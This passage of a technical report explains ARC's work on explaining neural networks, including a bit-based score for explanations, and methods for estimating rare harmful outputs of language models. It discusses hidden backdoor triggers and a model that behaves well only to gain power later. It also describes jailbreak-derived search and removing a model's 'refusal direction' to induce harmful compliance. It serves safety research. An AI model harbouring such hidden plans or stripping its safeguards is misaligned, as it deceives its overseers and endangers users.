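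$$\big(1 - 2^{-n}\big)^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}$$

For $n = 10$, this is about $10^{-445}$. The conjecture is that a fast program can read a circuit and a proposed explanation and check the explanation. Every circuit with the property would have some explanation of reasonable length that passes the check, while 99 per cent of random circuits would have none.

This is a much weaker requirement than a proof. The program may accept explanations for up to 1 per cent of random circuits, although a vastly smaller share have the property, so passing the check does not establish that a circuit has it. Also, the conjecture is only that an explanation exists, and finding it could be infeasible. Dunbar and Aaronson argue that if the conjecture is true, it would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure. If it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect AI models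 to contain some.

To extend the conjecture to neural networks, they needed random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. Otherwise we could not tell which properties would be coincidences. Suppose that two inputs have uncorrelated values at one layer, where the correlation is taken over the random choice of weights. At the next layer, their correlation is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)]^2}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]}$$

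where $\sigma$ is the network's nonlinear function and $z$ is a standard normal variable. For ReLU, a common choice that replaces negative values with zero, this equals $1/\pi$, or about 0.32. The correlation then rises towards 1 in deeper layers. If we subtract about 0.4 from the ReLU function so that its mean is zero, correlations between inputs shrink exponentially with depth instead. The function tanh has this property without adjustment.

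The result relies on an approximation for wide networks, and the dependence that remains may shrink much more slowly with size than it does in reversible circuits. Dunbar and Aaronson's neural-network version of the conjecture concerns tanh networks with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs, and the coincidence is that no input made up of 1s and −1s gives an all-negative output. They take no position on whether this version is true.

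As written, the property doesn't seem rare enough. There are $2^n$ such inputs, each with a $2^{-n}$ chance of an all-negative output, so about 37 per cent of networks would have the property if outputs were independent. No checker could accept all of these and still reject 99 per cent of networks. This looks easy to fix, for example by considering only the first half of the outputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) also studies wide random networks, and compares estimation with random testing.

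The principle also helps to answer the more basic objection that no single theory could cover both logical proof and statistical guesswork. According to this objection, the twin-prime argument succeeds because of what mathematicians know about primes, and it doesn't show which parts of a neural network to treat as independent. But someone explaining why a circuit's output is always 0 needs both kinds of reasoning. The last step might force the output to 0, which is a matter of logic. Or the output might depend on only three input bits, and a random rule has a 1 in 256 chance of giving 0 for all eight combinations of those bits.

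A completely general theory is probably out of reach, because some true statements have no proof in a given logical system and cryptography can hide the reason for a circuit's behaviour. A useful theory could still exist for a narrower class of networks, just as mathematicians can solve many equations even though no single method solves them all.

### Whether a search for structure can support a safety claim

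ARC hopes to reach robust conclusions by "having searched thoroughly enough for structure" instead of allowing for every structure that might exist. The value of such a search depends on how likely it was to find a problem.

Suppose we start with the estimate of $10^{-18}$ for the three events and a 1 per cent chance that the hidden trigger exists, which would raise the probability of catastrophe to $10^{-9}$. We then run a search that would find the trigger nine times out of ten, and it finds nothing. The chance that the trigger exists drops to about 0.1 per cent. Averaged over both possibilities, the probability of catastrophe is about $10^{-12}$, a million times the original estimate. Even if the search missed only one such trigger in a million, the probability would still be about $10^{-17}$.

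A very small heuristic estimate therefore mostly describes what happens if nobody has overlooked anything. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about their own figures, which measure uncertainty due to chance but not the possibility that a new argument will overturn them. A claim about average accuracy is less vulnerable to oversights, because an overlooked trigger that fires on one input in a billion barely changes the average.

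One argument for the method is that mathematicians use heuristic arguments widely and often find them persuasive. Christiano and colleagues took a random sample of Wikipedia's pages on unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for over 75 per cent of the conjectures. They caution against taking the figure too seriously, and it doesn't measure how often such arguments are right.

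Assuming no further structure may also work less well for neural networks than for number theory. Nobody chose the digits of π, but training adjusts all of a network's weights together to produce particular behaviour, so we should expect many of its parts to be related. To address this, ARC proposes building the explanation in parallel with training, so that it can take account of how the network acquired its structure, including any backdoor.

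So far, complete explanations exist only for tiny networks. ARC has closely studied three networks from *AlgZoo*, its collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters. It fully understands the smallest of the three but not the largest.

Comparing an estimate with a sample can show that an explanation is incomplete, as it did for Wu's noisy networks. This check works for accuracy, but no feasible number of tests could distinguish a failure probability of $10^{-18}$ from one of $10^{-12}$.

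## Scoring explanations in bits, and what the score leaves out

There may be no feasible test that reveals what an explanation has missed, so researchers need another way to judge how much of a network's behaviour it accounts for. ARC proposes a score called surprise accounting, which measures in bits how surprising the behaviour still is given the explanation, then adds the bits needed to state the explanation itself. The score works well on a small logic circuit. When a network has a long tail of weak mechanisms, however, an explanation scores better if it leaves out the rarest ones, including any that matter for safety.

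### The cost of an explanation and the surprise that remains

An event with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. A coin that lands heads has 1 bit, and a one-in-a-million event has about 20. ARC defines the score as

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise of the behaviour given the explanation}$$

The score adds two terms, both measured in bits. The first is the surprise of the explanation, which counts how many things had to "work out" for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour would be by chance, given what the explanation says. ARC compares these terms to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound. Length and tightness have different units, so there is no given rule for trading one against the other. With both terms in bits, a longer explanation is better exactly when it lowers the second term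 by more than it raises the first.

### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. In the top half, seven gates combine the inputs in pairs until one value is left. The bottom half does the same to the same inputs with another seven gates, and a final gate combines the two results. The gates look random, but the output is TRUE for every combination of inputs.

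Without an explanation, each of the $2^8 = 256$ possible inputs could equally well have given TRUE or FALSE. That is one bit per input, or 256 bits.

The final gate is an OR, which gives FALSE only when both its inputs are FALSE, so on random inputs it gives TRUE three-quarters of the time. Specifying that the gate is an OR takes 1 bit, because it was equally likely to be an AND. Each TRUE output now has a surprise of $\log_2(1/0.75) \approx 0.415$ bits, so the total falls to about 107.25 bits.

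The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each place in the top half where a NOT could go has a counterpart in the bottom half. For each of the eight original inputs, exactly one of the two places has a NOT. In the other seven pairs, which include the two inputs to the final gate, either both places have a NOT or neither does. Each of these 15 relationships had an even chance of failing, so together they add 15 bits to the score.

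Because of this pattern, the values that enter the top half are the opposites of those that enter the bottom half, a correlation of −1. Roughly speaking, a pair of gates preserves this opposition if one is an AND and the other an OR, and removes it if they are the same kind. The explanation doesn't yet include any pattern in the gates, so each layer halves the correlation, which is −0.125 at the final gate. This makes it slightly less likely that both inputs are FALSE, and the chance of TRUE rises to $0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.125 = 0.78125$. The explanation takes 15 bits to state and removes about 15.08 bits of surprise, a net saving of only about 0.08 bits.

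Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. These seven matches take 7 bits. By De Morgan's laws, NOT (A AND B), for example, is the same as (NOT A) OR (NOT B), so the bottom half now always gives the opposite of the top half. One input to the final OR gate must therefore be TRUE, so the output is always TRUE and no surprise remains.

| What the explanation includes | Its cost | Surprise left | Total |
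|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The OR gate and the NOT pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The OR gate and both patterns | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The AND/OR pattern would have saved nothing without the NOT pattern. The two halves would still have looked unrelated, so the 7 bits used to describe the AND/OR pattern would have raised the total to 114.25. Together the two patterns save about 84 bits. A search that adds one feature at a time and keeps only clear improvements could miss them both. It could also miss a network's weak mechanisms if they matter only in combination.

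ARC made the circuit by choosing the top half at random and copying it in negated form. This fixed 23 features that each had two options: seven gates and 14 possible NOTs in the bottom half, the final gate, and the match between its two inputs. ARC suggests comparing an explanation's total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour in general. If the two are equal, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. For a trained network the comparison would be far less exact, and a missing mechanism worth 50 bits would not be noticeable in a total of billions.

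The 23-bit explanation is also a proof, but a good explanation doesn't have to be a proof. If a circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, ARC would not expect to do better than treating its output as random.

### Scoring a sample and predicting the rest

We can confirm that the circuit always outputs TRUE by running it on all 256 inputs. For a large network, we don't yet know the behaviour on every input and are trying to find it out. When a reader raised this problem, Jacob Hilton, now ARC's vice-president of research, suggested finding the best explanation for the network's behaviour on a sample of inputs, then using it to predict the behaviour on the others.

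Suppose we had run only $k$ inputs and all gave TRUE. The OR-gate explanation would take $1 + 0.415k$ bits, and the full explanation would take 23 bits for any $k$. Once $k$ reaches 54, the full explanation has the lowest total of the four, and it correctly predicts the outputs for the inputs we haven't run (202 of them when $k = 54$).

This works because the same structure produces both the tested and the untested outputs. Suppose somebody added a few gates that force the output to FALSE on one input. A random sample of 54 inputs would miss that input 79 per cent of the time. In that case, describing the extra gates would add bits to the explanation without making the sample any less surprising, so the best-scoring explanation would leave them out.

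### Model selection and the choice of reference class

Surprise accounting resembles two older methods for choosing a statistical model. Minimum description length picks the model that needs the fewest bits to state both the model and the data given the model. The Bayesian information criterion, which ARC calls very similar, has the same two parts. Halved and converted to bits, it is

$$\frac{k}{2}\log_2 n + \log_2\frac{1}{\hat L}$$

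where $k$ is now the number of fitted parameters, $n$ is the number of observations and $\hat L$ is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data.

Hilton distinguishes surprise accounting, which is used to explain a model we already have, from methods such as minimum description length, which are used to choose a model for a dataset. If the dataset is the 256 inputs, each labelled TRUE, minimum description length would give a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. That circuit describes the outputs perfectly but doesn't explain why this arrangement of 15 AND and OR gates produces them.

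An explanation's score in bits also depends on a reference class, the collection of possible circuits we use to judge what counts as a coincidence. ARC assumes that AND and OR are equally likely, and that each NOT is as likely to be present as absent. If nine gates in ten were ORs instead, a pair with one AND and one OR would have a probability of 0.18 rather than 0.5, and the full explanation would take about 32 bits instead of 23, even though the circuit is the same.

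Hilton concedes that the choice is somewhat arbitrary and that this is an obstacle to a formal definition. He said ARC was preparing a paper on the subject but that the core issue was unresolved. He also wants to allow explanations that combine several reference classes, or that use classes that don't match a precise probability distribution.

The choice of which networks to compare against could matter a great deal for a trained network. Almost everything it has learned would be a remarkable coincidence in a network with random weights, but most of it is unsurprising among networks trained on similar data. Any bad behaviour that such training commonly produces is also unsurprising among those networks.

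The score can also mislead if it doesn't count computation. If the estimator had a setting that made it run all 256 inputs, selecting that setting would take one bit and leave no surprise, so the total would be 1 bit. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account that ARC published in 2026, discusses a similar case. In principle, a short program and a random seed specify every weight of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without a training set, but running that program means repeating the training. The post suggests describing structure through a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

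The idea draws on sophistication, a measure from complexity theory. Informally, the sophistication of an object is the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the object looks like a typical random member. For a neural network, this means finding a suitable reference class. The post calls this part of the agenda half-baked and says that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind.

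### When a weak mechanism is worth describing

Suppose that describing a mechanism costs $c$ bits and saves $s$ bits on every input where the mechanism is active. If we score $N$ inputs and the mechanism is active on a fraction $q$ of them, the description pays for itself when

$$Nqs > c, \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{c}{Ns}$$

If an explanation is scored on a million inputs, and including a mechanism adds 50 bits to the explanation but saves one bit on each input where the mechanism is active, then including it improves the score only if it is active on more than $5 \times 10^{-5}$ of inputs, or one in 20,000. A mechanism that is active on one input in a billion saves an expected total of 0.001 bits, so the best-scoring explanation leaves it out. It would be included only if there were more than 50 billion scored inputs.

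A weak mechanism can still belong in an explanation. Over a million inputs, a mechanism that is active on a tenth of them and saves 0.01 bits each time saves 1,000 bits in total. The saving shrinks if other mechanisms have the same effect, as in the arithmetic circuit, where several rules support the same answer.

A single observed failure can change the result. If an explanation that omits the mechanism behind a failure gives that failure a probability of $10^{-18}$, seeing it once adds about 60 bits of surprise, which is more than the 50 bits needed to describe the mechanism. Including the mechanism then improves the score, but only after testing has already found the failure.

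The same comparison can be used to decide whether a lookup table counts as an explanation of memorised facts. For the hypothetical network that adds two numbers from 0 to 300, a table of all 90,601 answers would take about 836,000 bits, at 9.2 bits per answer. If the network uses a general method, describing that method should take far fewer bits. If it had memorised randomly assigned answers, no explanation would score better than the table, and ARC would accept the table as good enough. But a table doesn't predict the answers for inputs outside it, so even the best available explanation may not help with untested inputs.

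### The problem of deciding what to explain

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, objects that nobody knows how to direct an explanation towards the structure that matters. In the plan he describes, an automatic search builds the explanation with a limited share of the computation used to train the network. The search starts with whatever is easiest to explain and most important to the score. The hope is that it covers everything that could hide deception before its computation runs out.

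The search has to leave some facts unexplained. When GPT-2 completes "Barack" with "Obama", the reason lies in recent history, which no analysis of the weights can recover. But if the search also leaves unexplained why the model behaves well when we ask it to, it will miss a model that behaves well only to gain power later.

The search must not go too deep either. Matolcsi imagines a model that knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. An explanation based on gravity would seem better, so the search might use its budget to rediscover Newton's theory, which the model never learned.

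Rare, dangerous structure is the hardest case. A model's hidden plan may not improve its performance or make its behaviour simpler to describe. Matolcsi argues that the search must still find an explanation of the plan, without using capacity on everything else that is equally irrelevant to performance.

To include the one-in-a-billion mechanism, we would have to lower the break-even threshold by a factor of 50,000, either by scoring more inputs or by giving rare inputs more weight. The explanation would then also include every other mechanism above the new threshold. If mechanism frequencies roughly followed Zipf's law, as word frequencies do, the number of mechanisms above a given frequency would be inversely proportional to that frequency, so the explanation would have to describe 50,000 times as many of them.

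### How far ARC's replies go

Hilton had already suggested a way to focus on rare events, modelled on how networks are fine-tuned. Researchers would first find the best explanation of the network's overall loss. This should favour explanations that cover its behaviour broadly. They would then fine-tune that explanation with an objective that concentrates on the tail event they are worried about.

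If the new objective weighted the dangerous mechanism as if it were active on one scored input in 1,000, describing it would save 1,000 bits, far more than the 50 bits the description adds. The description might also add fewer than 50 bits, since the mechanism may reuse parts that the general explanation already covers.

This largely answers the objection for failures that researchers can specify in advance, because they can ignore other rare behaviour, but it doesn't help with failures that nobody has thought to specify. The objective must also respond to a mechanism that no sampled input has activated. One idea at ARC was to attach a slow but reliable catastrophe detector to the network and explain why the detector almost never raises an alarm. According to Matolcsi, ARC had no plan for tracing the detector's signal back to the relevant parts of the network. Hilton said that, for rare events,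 ARC was considering objectives other than surprise accounting, and Wu and Hilton later tested simpler methods on small transformers.

ARC also proposes building the explanation alongside training, which should help with anything that training directly rewarded. If a saboteur plants a backdoor through one training example in 1,000, the backdoor's mechanism is far above the threshold during training, even if the trigger later appears on only one input in a billion.

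It should help less with weak mechanisms that happen to line up on a rare input, because training may never have rewarded that combination. It should also help less with a hidden plan that emerged as a side effect. Matolcsi adds that a company may keep adapting a base model it trained before ARC's method existed, and the company might then have to train a new one from scratch.

In his response to Matolcsi, Hilton agreed that explaining so much looks daunting but still considered it a promising target. He later accepted that no realistic application can avoid the question of which facts to treat as given.

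Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, now thinks the explanation doesn't need to leave out structure to save space. For a network with a trillion parameters, he hopes for an explanation of about the same size that covers all of its learned structure. The estimator would use more computation to handle unstructured details. ARC would still have to choose which facts about the outside world to model, and Christiano would prefer the simplest ones from which the network's performance follows.

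A 50-bit mechanism would fit easily into an explanation of that size. But the search has to find it, and if total surprise guides the search, the reward for finding it is still 0.001 bits. Christiano also allows that a very specific question may need extra advice roughly as long as the question. Somebody would first have to know enough about a hidden trigger to ask about it.

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* had already called finding sufficiently specific explanations a natural candidate for the main technical risk. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano says it is very likely that neural network behaviour has good explanations, but he puts the chance that they are not much harder to find than the behaviour itself at "less than 50-50". He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work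 obsolete, while Matolcsi put it at roughly zero. If the approach is going to fail, Christiano thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

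## Estimating the probability of outputs too rare to sample

No one can yet fully explain a large network, but a developer may need only one number, such as the probability that the network produces a particular output. If that probability is far below one over the number of test runs, random sampling nearly always gives an estimate of zero. Researchers have tried two alternatives. One is to change the inputs or the model so that the rare output becomes common, then correct for the change. The other is to measure something that varies on ordinary runs and extrapolate from it. Both can be much more accurate than random sampling, but neither gives an upper bound without further assumptions.

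### The task in a small language model

Wu and Hilton start from a model $M$, a formally specified input distribution $D$ and a target token $t$. The task is to estimate

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[M(x) = t] = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[z_t(x) > z_k(x)\ \text{for all } k \neq t\big]$$

where $z_k(x)$ is again the logit of token $k$. The model always picks the token with the highest logit, so the only randomness is in the input.

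They used three transformers, with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Their eight input distributions draw every token independently. One produces random hexadecimal strings, another produces random English words, and a third produces strings of capital letters after "He screamed:". They developed their methods on four of the distributions and kept the other four for a final test, which gave similar results.

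The true probabilities were measured by running each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. Up to 256 tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ were then chosen as targets. The rarest of these appeared only about four times, so their measured probabilities are rough. Each estimation method could use about $2^{16}$ (65,536) model runs. A random sample of that size has less than a 1 per cent chance of containing an output with a probability of $10^{-7}$.

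### Changing the inputs and correcting for the change

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution $q$, under which the target output is more common. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of input $x$, each sampled input gets the weight $p(x)/q(x)$:

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[M(x) = t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{M(x) = t\}\right]$$

The formula is exact as long as $q$ can produce every input that $p$ can produce and that leads to the target.

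If each word of a three-word input is independently "red" with a probability of 1 per cent, and the model fails only on "red red red", the true failure probability is $0.01^3 = 10^{-6}$. Raising the probability of "red" to 50 per cent in each position, and shrinking the probabilities of all other words in proportion, makes one input in eight cause a failure. Each failure then has a weight of $(0.01/0.5)^3 = 8 \times 10^{-6}$, so the weighted average is $\tfrac{1}{8} \times 8 \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-6}$, which matches the true probability. With 1,000 samples, the estimate is typically within about 8 per cent of the truth. Sampling from the original distribution would need about 140 million inputs for the same precision.

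In the example, we knew which word to favour. Wu and Hilton's two importance-sampling methods both use gradients to identify which tokens to favour, by estimating how much each possible token change would raise the target's logit.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) starts with the original distribution and draws a batch of 256 inputs. It raises the probability of tokens that, on average, increase the target's logit, then draws the next batch from the adjusted distribution. After 256 batches, it averages the weighted estimates. The method adjusts each position separately, so it cannot learn, for example, that the target appears only when the last two tokens match.

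Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can pick up such combinations. It takes a random walk through the possible inputs, changing one token at a time. The gradient suggests a replacement token, and an acceptance rule ensures that in the long run the walk visits inputs in proportion to

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,\exp\!\big(z_t(x)/T\big)$$

where $T$ controls how strongly the walk favours a high target logit. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that searches for prompts that get past a model's safety training. They note that any such method of attack can be turned into an importance-sampling method, provided that the weights can be calculated.

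### Extrapolating from the activations

Activation extrapolation runs the model only on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to its activations or logits, and calculates how often that distribution would give the target. The simplest version, Gaussian Logit Difference, fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) applies the presumption of independence instead:

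1. Run the model on $n = 65{,}536$ random inputs and record the final activation vector for each, just before the last matrix turns it into logits.
2. Shift and rescale these vectors so that every direction has mean 0 and variance 1, and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated.
3. Find the shortest vector in the rescaled space that would make the model output the target, and call its direction $d$. If the activations were normally distributed, this would be the likeliest vector to produce the target.
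4. Split every recorded vector into a part $a$ along $d$ and a remainder $b$.
5. Treat $a$ and $b$ as independent and combine every $a$ with every $b$. This gives $n^2$, or about 4.3 billion, synthetic activation vectors.
6. Report the share of them that would produce the target:

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,\Big|\big\{(i,j) : a^{(i)} + b^{(j)} \in S\big\}\Big|$$

Here $S$ is the set of vectors for which the target has the highest logit. For any given $b$, the values of $a$ that produce the target form a single interval, so a program can sort the $a$ values and count how many fall inside instead of testing all 4.3 billion combinations one by one.

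QLD helps most when the two parts contribute equally to the rare output. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with two independent normal variables, $a$ and $b$. If the output depends equally on both, QLD needs around $p^{-1/2}$ samples for an output with probability $p$, or 10,000 when $p$ is $10^{-8}$. At the same $p$, it needs about 28,000 if $b$ counts twice as much as $a$, and 100 million if only one variable matters, the same as random sampling.

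The method also needs $a$ and $b$ to be truly independent, whereas the rescaling only makes them uncorrelated.

### Why importance sampling won

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ by the Itakura–Saito loss:

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1$$

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero would have an infinite loss, so each method's estimates were first adjusted with a fitted curve. The stand-in for random sampling was the best single constant, which gives every target the same estimated probability.

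| Method | Loss, 1 layer | Loss, 2 layers | Loss, 4 layers | Typical error, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | Factor of 14 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | Factor of 12 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | Factor of 9 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | Factor of 7 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | Factor of 5 |

Wu and Hilton also report the average squared error of the logarithms, which the last column converts into a multiple of the true probability. Even the best method was typically off by a factor of five. The fitted curve used the true probabilities of the other target tokens, which a developer would not have when estimating an unknown risk.

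Importance sampling gave the best estimates overall because, in models this small, gradients were good enough for finding inputs that produce the target. ITGIS did best on the one-layer model and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. QLD beat both in only one of the 24 pairings of a model with an input distribution. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, it improved but levelled off at a worse score than the importance-sampling methods, so its main problem was the false assumption of independence.

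The comparison slightly favors the importance-sampling methods because they use more compute than QLD. They need a new set of runs for every target token and also have to compute gradients, while QLD can use the same 65,536 runs for all 256 targets.

### Failures that search cannot find

Importance sampling gives a positive estimate only if it finds at least one input that produces the target. Wu and Hilton's counterexample is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find an input with a given hash is to keep guessing.

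Suppose a model fails whenever the first 40 bits of its input's hash match a fixed pattern. If we treat the hash as random, the failure probability is $2^{-40}$, or about $9 \times 10^{-13}$. A search would need around a trillion guesses to find one failing input, because a hash that almost matches the pattern gives no information about how to change the input. An importance sampling estimate from 65,536 runs would almost certainly be zero.

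QLD would probably miss this failure too. If the mechanism behind it is inactive on every ordinary input, the recorded activations do not reflect it. The correct figure of $2^{-40}$ comes from knowing how the model computes its output. Wu and Hilton see QLD only as an early proof of concept for estimates that would use such knowledge.

The experiment also leaves out much of what matters in practice. Real inputs don't consist of independent tokens, and ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* points out that a developer worried about one particular token could block it with a filter. Serious failures are more likely to involve long answers or sequences of actions.

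### Rare inputs and rare samples

Language models in everyday use usually choose each token at random, according to the probabilities they assign. The same prompt can therefore get a safe answer 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time. Write $Q(x)$ for the probability that a sampled answer to prompt $x$ is harmful. The overall probability of harm is then the average of $Q(x)$ over the prompts:

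$$\Pr[\text{harm}] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[Q(x)\big]$$

If a model's overall rate of harmful answers is one in a million, this could mean that every prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, or that one prompt in a million gets a harmful answer every time. A developer may be able to remove the risk in the first case by making the model always choose its most probable token, but this doesn't work in the second. Wu and Hilton study rare inputs because their models give a fixed output for each input. Most later studies fix a prompt and estimate how often the model gives a rare answer to it.

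Angell and colleagues measured how much testers can miss by sampling only one answer per prompt. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without trying to bypass the models' safeguards, and had another model judge the answers.

| Model | Harmful when always choosing the most probable token | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% of requests |
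| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Errors by the judge could account for some of this increase. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63 per cent of requests even for a perfectly safe model. The low figures for Phi-4 and Olmo suggest its error rate is usually lower than that, but any study of very rare outputs needs a judge that makes errors less often than those outputs occur.

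### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

To avoid drawing 10,000 samples per request, Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the answers instead of the inputs. They create a less safe version of the model by weakening its "refusal direction", a direction in its activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They sample answers from this version and weight each harmful answer $y$ by

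$$\frac{p_{\text{target}}(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_{\text{target}}$ is the probability under the original model and $q$ is the probability under the altered one.

The weight is a product with one factor per token, so small differences between the two models compound. If the models differ by 5 per cent in the same direction on each of 200 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of more than 17,000. A few answers with large weights can then dominate the estimate. To limit this, the researchers mix some of the original model's probabilities into each step, or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens so that later tokens don't affect the weight. They choose the strength of these adjustments using a tenth of the requests.

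With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. The researchers report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and that 500 can be enough for a probability of around $10^{-4}$. The method also worked on harmless but leading questions, for which they estimated how often two of the models flattered the user or made up facts.

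The comparison excludes requests for which none of the 10,000 direct samples was harmful, so it tests the method only down to probabilities of about $10^{-4}$. Some of the paper's estimates are far lower, including one of $5 \times 10^{-12}$, and 10,000 direct samples are too few to confirm them.

These estimates can also change drastically with the wording of a request, so a very low estimate for one wording is weak evidence about other wordings. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of nearly every request. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated probability of $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ of giving a harmful answer. For the riskiest paraphrase of that request, the estimate was 0.28. Picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates tends to exaggerate the difference, but direct sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the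 highest estimates produce harmful answers within fewer samples.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a random walk through possible continuations of a prompt. The researchers studied TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, with a single prompt about a rhinoceros in a forest. The rare event was a continuation with an unusually high or low score on a standard readability index. At each step, their program cuts the current story at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result with a bias towards extreme scores. The bias grows in ten stages, and the researchers then reweight the samples from all stages to recover the original distribution.

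With about 400 million generated tokens, this method reached probabilities several orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling did with the same number. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of the walks, some estimates in the tails changed by nearly 100%, so those estimates probably give only the right order of magnitude. Among the rare outputs sampled, many of the stories with the highest scores repeated a single syllable dozens of times.

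The walk needs a score, such as readability, that rises gradually as the walk gets closer to the rare event. A yes-or-no judgment of harm does not rise gradually. For a behaviour that is almost always absent, researchers would first have to find a gradual measure that correlates with it.

### Extrapolating from a weakened model

Pernice and Aranguri's post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026) also uses a less safe version of a model, but it extrapolates instead of reweighting. They blend the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a copy without its refusal direction, and vary the original model's share $\alpha$ from 0 (the unsafe copy) to 1 (the original). They found that once the blend complies with a harmful request less than about 50 per cent of the time, the logarithm of its compliance rate falls roughly linearly as $\alpha$ rises. They measure the rate where it is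 high enough to observe, then extend the line to $\alpha = 1$ to estimate the original model's rate.

For example, if a blend complies 10 per cent of the time at $\alpha = 0.6$ and 1 per cent at 0.7, the line reaches $10^{-5}$ at $\alpha = 1$. This estimate is sensitive to small errors. In 100 samples, a rate of 1 per cent is a single harmful answer, and three harmful answers would raise the estimate to about $8 \times 10^{-4}$, which is 80 times higher. Using more values of $\alpha$ reduces this sensitivity, and Pernice and Aranguri measured the rate at steps of 0.05.

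They tested the method on requests for which the original model gave no harmful answer in 100 samples. The task was to distinguish requests that got at least one harmful answer in 100,000 samples from those that got none. Their method matched the performance of random sampling while using up to 30 times fewer samples. But the score depends only on whether requests in the first group get higher estimates than those in the second, so it would be the same if every estimated probability were 100 times too low.

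The method also beat importance sampling in this test. However, Pernice and Aranguri's version of importance sampling drew samples directly from the unsafe copy, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues use to control the weights, so it is unclear which method is better when both are well tuned. Pernice and Aranguri also say that the straight-line relation is only an observation and may not hold in other settings.

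### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A developer who can estimate $Q(x)$ for individual prompts still needs to know its highest value across the many prompts that users will send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts this maximum from a few hundred test prompts using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

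They convert each prompt's probability into a score, $-\ln(-\ln Q(x))$. They then take the ten highest scores, fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it, and extend the line. If $Q_n$ is the level that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, the line amounts to

$$-\ln Q_n = c\,n^{-k}$$

for two fitted constants $c$ and $k$. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a probability above $e^{-16}$, or about one in nine million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above $e^{-8}$, or about one in 3,000. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in $n$. The forecast for one prompt in 10,000 is then $e^{-4}$, or about 2 per cent, and for one in 100,000 it is $e^{-2}$, or about 14 per cent. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would probably show nothing wrong.

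Jones and colleagues tested this on two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions, using machine-written prompts about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save compute, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence per substance, which takes a single run of the model. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones.

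The extreme-value method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, but their average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average and gave too low a figure in 72 per cent of cases. The extreme-value forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, so a developer who treated them as upper limits would still have been wrong about a third of the time.

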